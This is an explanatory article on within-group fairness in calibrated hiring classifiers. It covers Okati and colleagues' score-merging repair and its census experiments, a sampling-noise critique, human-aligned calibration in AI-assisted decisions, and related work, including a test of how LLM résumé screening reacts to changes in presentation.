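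### The price in shortlist places

Suppose that an employer wants 15 qualified candidates in expectation from the pool of 90. The 2022 formula for the shortest shortlist gives these sizes:

| Scores used | Distinct scores | Expected shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 30 |
| Best merger | 0.3, 0.45 | 33.3 |
| Everything merged | 0.4 | 37.5 |

With the original scores, the employer fills the shortlist with everyone in bin 3. After the best merger, the employer draws lots among the 60 people in bins 2 and 3, each of whom has a 56% chance of a place. This repair adds 3.3 places to the shortlist, whereas Pool Adjacent Violators would have added 7.5.

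An employer who could use group membership would need only 20 places. All 15 members of group 1 in bin 3 would contribute 12 qualified people in expectation, and 5 members of group 2 from bin 2 would contribute the other 3.

### Reversals that the new scores hide

In his February 2024 talk *Improving Decision Making with Artificial Intelligence, Fairly*, Gomez Rodriguez said the method ensures within-group fairness "by construction". This is true for the new scores, but candidates can still be in the wrong order according to the old ones. Okati and colleagues do not discuss this, though a short calculation shows that it happens in their example.

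After the best merger, group 1's members from bin 2 score 0.45 and those from bin 1 score 0.3. Yet only 20% of those from bin 2 are qualified, compared with 40% of those from bin 1. The new classifier is still within-group monotone because the merged cell also contains group 1's members from bin 3, of whom 80% are qualified, and they raise its average to 50%.

With a target of 15, the original shortlist did not have this problem in group 1, because it excluded everyone in bins 1 and 2. With the repaired scores, the shortlist includes about 8 of the 15 group 1 members in bin 2 and none of the 15 in bin 1.

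The repair does benefit group 2. The original shortlist included its members from bin 3, who had a 20% chance of being qualified, and rejected those from bin 2, who had a 60% chance. After the repair, members of both bins have the same chance of being shortlisted, but the lottery can still pick a weaker candidate over a stronger one.

A stricter condition would also rule out reversals between the old bins, so that the common ranking never put a group's weaker members ahead of its stronger ones. In this example, only the complete merger would satisfy it, even though that merger makes Pool Adjacent Violators look wasteful. Group 1's rates rule out placing bin 2 above bin 1, and group 2's rule out placing bin 1 above bin 2, so the two bins must tie. Bins 2 and 3 must tie for the same kind of reason.

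Okati and colleagues acknowledge that longer shortlists mean more work, such as extra interviews, but argue that this shifts the burden of a poor classifier from the applicants to the decision maker. In the example, some applicants are also worse off. The 12 qualified members of group 1 expected in bin 3 were certain of a place under the original scores, but about 5 of them now lose their places to other qualified candidates. The argument also assumes that the employer will lengthen the shortlist. An employer who can interview only 30 people would expect to find 13.5 qualified candidates instead of 15.

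If very few scores remain after the repair, the authors advise the decision maker to reconsider using the classifier at all. In the 2024 talk, Gomez Rodriguez said it would be "very challenging, if not impossible" to assess from observational data how the repair affects the final choices of the people who review the shortlist. He called for studies with human participants.

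## The census experiments and later work, 2023 to 2026

Okati and colleagues used US Census survey records of about 3.2 million people to test how often a calibrated classifier puts a group's members in the wrong order and how much longer shortlists become after their repair.

### The census test

Each record contains sixteen features, such as age and marital status, and shows whether the person has a job. The experiments use employment as a proxy for being qualified. The authors call this proxy imperfect, and it would count a retired engineer as unqualified, for example. The authors suggest that educational attainment might suit academic hiring, and years of experience might suit craft jobs.

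They split the records at random into two halves. They drew 100,000 people from one half to train a logistic regression model, which predicted employment correctly about 74% of the time. They drew another 50,000 from the same half to sort the model's outputs into bins of roughly equal size and estimate the share of employed people in each bin, overall and by group. The other half supplied 100 simulated pools of 100 applicants. They ran separate experiments with groups defined by citizenship status, race, gender and disability, and repeated each one 100 times.

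A person counted as potentially affected if their group had a lower employment rate at some score higher than theirs. With 15 bins, this was true of more than 30% of people who were not US citizens, but of almost nobody born in the US. Across the whole population, the share was below 5% with up to 10 bins and above 12% with 40, whichever attribute defined the groups. Because using more bins tends to make a calibrated classifier more accurate, the authors suggest that high accuracy may come with more within-group unfairness.

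The share was slightly lower in the simulated pools, where someone with the higher score also had to be present. As printed, the formula for the pools doesn't require that person to belong to the same group. A non-citizen could therefore count as affected in a pool with no other non-citizens.

With a target of five qualified people per pool, shortlists based on the repaired scores were only slightly longer than the originals, and other targets gave similar results. The dynamic programme also kept more distinct scores than Pool Adjacent Violators and produced shorter lists. But five qualified people from a pool of 100 is an easy target, which the top one or two bins can meet. Neighbouring scores there differ by only a few percentage points, so merging them adds little to the length of the shortlist, and merging lower bins has no effect on it.

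The shortlist comparison also measures only how much longer the repair makes the shortlists. The researchers built each list by adding people from the top of the pool until their scores summed to five. They did not report how many employed non-citizens gained or lost a place.

In most of the experiments, no way of merging the bins achieved within-group calibration exactly. Gomez Rodriguez and his coauthors therefore let each group's rate differ from the score by some margin, and searched for the smallest margin that worked. This margin hardly changed with the number of bins, but was larger where the groups' rates differed more. The resulting classifiers had far fewer distinct scores, and in some of them a group's rates still did not always rise with the score.

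### Sampling noise

The 30% figure for non-citizens is hard to interpret because the measure counts reversals of any size. If a group's estimated rate is 71.2% at one score and 71.1% at a higher one, all its members at the lower score count as potentially affected. Okati and colleagues estimated these rates from the 50,000 calibration records and mention no separate sample for counting the reversals. When a bin contains few members of a group, chance alone can make correctly ordered rates look reversed.

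A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that a group makes up the same share of every bin, and that its true rate rises in equal steps from 0 in the lowest bin to 90% in the highest. For rates near 50%, where the noise is greatest, the results are:

| Group's share of each bin | Number of bins | Members per bin | Standard error of the group's rate | Chance that two neighbouring rates look reversed |
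|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 167 | 3.9 points | 12% |
| 5% | 40 | 63 | 6.3 points | 40% |
| 90% | 15 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | almost 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 1,125 | 1.5 points | 14% |

Noise alone would therefore produce the pattern in the paper, with more reversals in small groups than in large ones and more at 40 bins than at 15. With 40 bins, even a group making up 90% of the population would often appear to have bins in the wrong order. This undermines the suggestion that greater accuracy reduces fairness, because using more bins also leaves fewer people in each.

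With 15 bins, the calculation accounts for less than half of the 30% among non-citizens. Some of the remainder may be real, but false reversals are more common where scores lie close together, as they do near the top. If a group of the same size had true rates of 79% and 82% in two neighbouring bins, the rates would look reversed about 24% of the time. For a group whose rate hardly rises from one bin to the next, the chance approaches one half.

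Repeating the experiment 100 times does not solve this, because each repetition draws a new sample of the same size. Each count therefore includes false reversals, and so does the average. A larger sample would have helped. The half of the data reserved for testing contains about 1.6 million people. If the researchers had used all of them to count reversals, the standard error for the 5% group would have been about 0.7 points with 15 bins and 1.1 points with 40.

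The authors state that they treat the rates as exactly known for simplicity, and that the method can be adapted to noisy estimates if the errors can be bounded. Without this adjustment, the repair may merge bins that were already in the right order and leave some misordered bins unmerged. The repaired scores are monotone on the records used to build them, but may not be monotone for new applicants.

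A real reversal also affects who is selected only if the cutoff falls between the two scores. An employer who wants five qualified people from a pool of 100 sets the cutoff near the top, so a reversal between two low scores makes no difference. The share of people who would lose a place to a weaker member of their own group is therefore smaller than the share who are potentially affected, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

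### From demographic groups to the decision maker's confidence

Gomez Rodriguez presented the work to a wider audience in a February 2024 talk for the European Research Council, which funds the work. He described how researchers had learned to make AI models perform about equally well for different groups, then asked, "Are we done?" and turned to fairness within groups. He said the census simulations validated that the method "truly satisfies within-group fairness", but the published results do not include a test of the repaired order on new people.

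The talk also placed the method within a larger project on decision support that works for everyone involved, including the decision makers. AI advice improves some people's decisions and makes others' worse. By then, Gomez Rodriguez and Nina Corvelo Benz, a doctoral researcher at his institute and ETH Zurich, had applied a similar idea to this problem.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, considered a doctor who has some confidence that a treatment will help and then sees an AI model's confidence. They argued that a rational doctor who treats a patient at given levels of confidence would also treat if either level were higher. They proved (Theorem 3) that following this rule can prevent the best decisions, even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a reliable guide on average.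 This can happen because the AI's confidence is calibrated over all patients together, but among patients about whom the doctor is equally confident, higher AI confidence may mean a lower chance of success.

This is the 2023 screening problem with the doctor's confidence in place of a demographic group. The earlier 200-candidate example can illustrate it if the majority are now patients the doctor thinks are less likely to benefit from treatment, and the minority are those the doctor thinks are more likely to benefit. Within the minority, treatment helps 60% of patients with an AI confidence of 0.4, but only 40% of those at 0.6. The best policy is to treat the patients at 0.4 and not those at 0.6, which a doctor cannot do if they are always more likely to treat patients when the AI's confidence is higher.

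The proposed remedy is human alignment, which requires that the success rate never fall when the doctor's confidence, the AI's confidence or both rise. This is stricter than within-group monotonicity because confidence levels, unlike demographic groups, have a natural order, so patients at different levels must also be in the right order. If alignment holds except for errors of at most $\alpha$, some rule under which higher confidence never makes a positive decision less likely comes close to the best possible decisions. When a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected loss is at most $2.5\alpha$.

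The authors showed that multicalibration with respect to the doctor's confidence is enough to guarantee alignment. Multicalibration here means that the AI's confidence is calibrated separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. The corresponding condition in screening is within-group calibration, which Okati and colleagues considered too demanding. The condition is easier to meet here because the AI system may use the doctor's stated confidence as an input, whereas a screening classifier often may not use group membership.

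### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 participants in an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. The player guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

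Three groups of about 100 players received advice from the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards made a pile look less red when it was redder than the AI's confidence implied, and more red when it was less red than implied. The largest drop in the true chance of red from a pair of lower confidence values to a pair of higher ones was 0.20 in this group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

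The outcome measure was how often the final guess matched the pile's majority colour, which is the best guess available. In rounds where the player's first guess was not the majority colour, players in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The evidence for this was very strong, but the groups had also seen different selections of cards. Comparing only rounds with equally good first guesses reduces this problem but does not remove it.

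A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because its players saw cards selected in the same way as in the least aligned group, but with the AI's confidence adjusted by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. The largest drop shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the best colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence was strong for rounds that began with a good guess and weak for those that began with a bad one. The researchers expect larger gains from finer bins or more calibration data.

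The experiment had no candidates, shortlists or demographic groups, so it does not show how within-group monotone scores would affect who gets hired.

### When is it right to reorder a group?

Other researchers have examined how fairness methods change the order of people within groups. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, applied seven such methods to five datasets and compared each new ranking with the original model's. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other.

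Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model cannot infer people's sex from its output. On the Adult income data, it gave a tau of 0.78 among women, meaning that about one in nine pairs of women swapped order. A method that recodes everyone's features to hide their sex gave 0.002, so the women's new order was almost unrelated to the old one. On a dataset of law students, another method gave −0.87 among non-white students, close to a complete reversal. The researchers used the methods' default settings and did not tune the underlying model, so careful users might see less extreme results. Methods that only set separate cutoffs for each group left the order within each group unchanged.

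Changing the order in which a model ranks people can also improve the ranking. The original model scored a randomly chosen high-income woman above a randomly chosen low-income woman 81.1% of the time. Adversarial debiasing raised this to 83.4%, while recoding the features reduced it to 50.1%, which is about chance.

Goethals and colleagues also asked when reordering is justified. They assumed that each person has a fair probability of deserving a positive decision, and that a model has learned different scores from biased records. In their example, women earn 10% less than equally educated men, so the model gives them scores 10% lower. Setting the women's cutoff at nine-tenths of the men's corrects this without reordering the women. Their Theorem 3.7 states that separate cutoffs can reproduce all the best decisions under the fair probabilities if and only if the model already ranks each group's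 members in the fair order. Reordering a group therefore makes sense only if the records are biased within that group.

This is compatible with the case for within-group monotonicity, in which scores can need repair even when the records are fair. The theorem assumes the most accurate model that the biased data allow, using everyone's features and group. A classifier that is only calibrated on average may be far less accurate, and its errors can rank members of a group in the wrong order. The improvement among women in the Adult data suggests that the original model there was also less accurate than the theorem assumes.

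The theorem raises a difficulty for the repair, which uses the recorded labels to determine the correct order within a group. Suppose employers have often passed over qualified mothers. Employment records would then make mothers look less qualified than other women, and a classifier that ranked them lower could pass as within-group monotone. If a fairer classifier ranked them higher, the repair might treat this as a reversal and merge the scores. The census experiment cannot reveal such cases, because it uses employment as its measure of qualification.

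### Related measures since 2024

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), which studies who applies for jobs, uses a condition similar to within-group monotonicity but weaker. The condition requires only that candidates above any cutoff be, on average, at least as likely to be qualified as those exactly at it. When this holds within a group, raising the cutoff never lowers the share of its selected members who are qualified. The group's members use that share to judge whether applying is worthwhile.

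More recent papers use "within-group fairness" for different things. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured it in recommender systems by how much recommendation quality varied among a group's members, using the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality. For one film recommender, the index was 0.13 between groups but 0.71 between individuals, so recommendation quality differed widely from person to person even though group averages were similar. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) proposed training classifiers with a penalty for differences between groups in the risk of misclassification. It assessed unfairness within groups with inequality indices from economics, much as Speicher and colleagues had in 2018. Neither paper's measure shows whether a group's stronger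 candidates score higher than its weaker ones.

A test of résumé screening comes closer to that question, though it does not divide candidates into groups. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates of known strength for 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five styles and had six small, openly available language models score the results. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. When only the presentation changed, it still altered its decision in about 30% of comparisons, and Mistral-7B did so in 41%. They did not test larger or proprietary screening systems.

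This kind of instability would be a problem for the 2023 repair, because if applicants can change bins by rewording their résumés, the rates estimated from past applicants may no longer apply to them.
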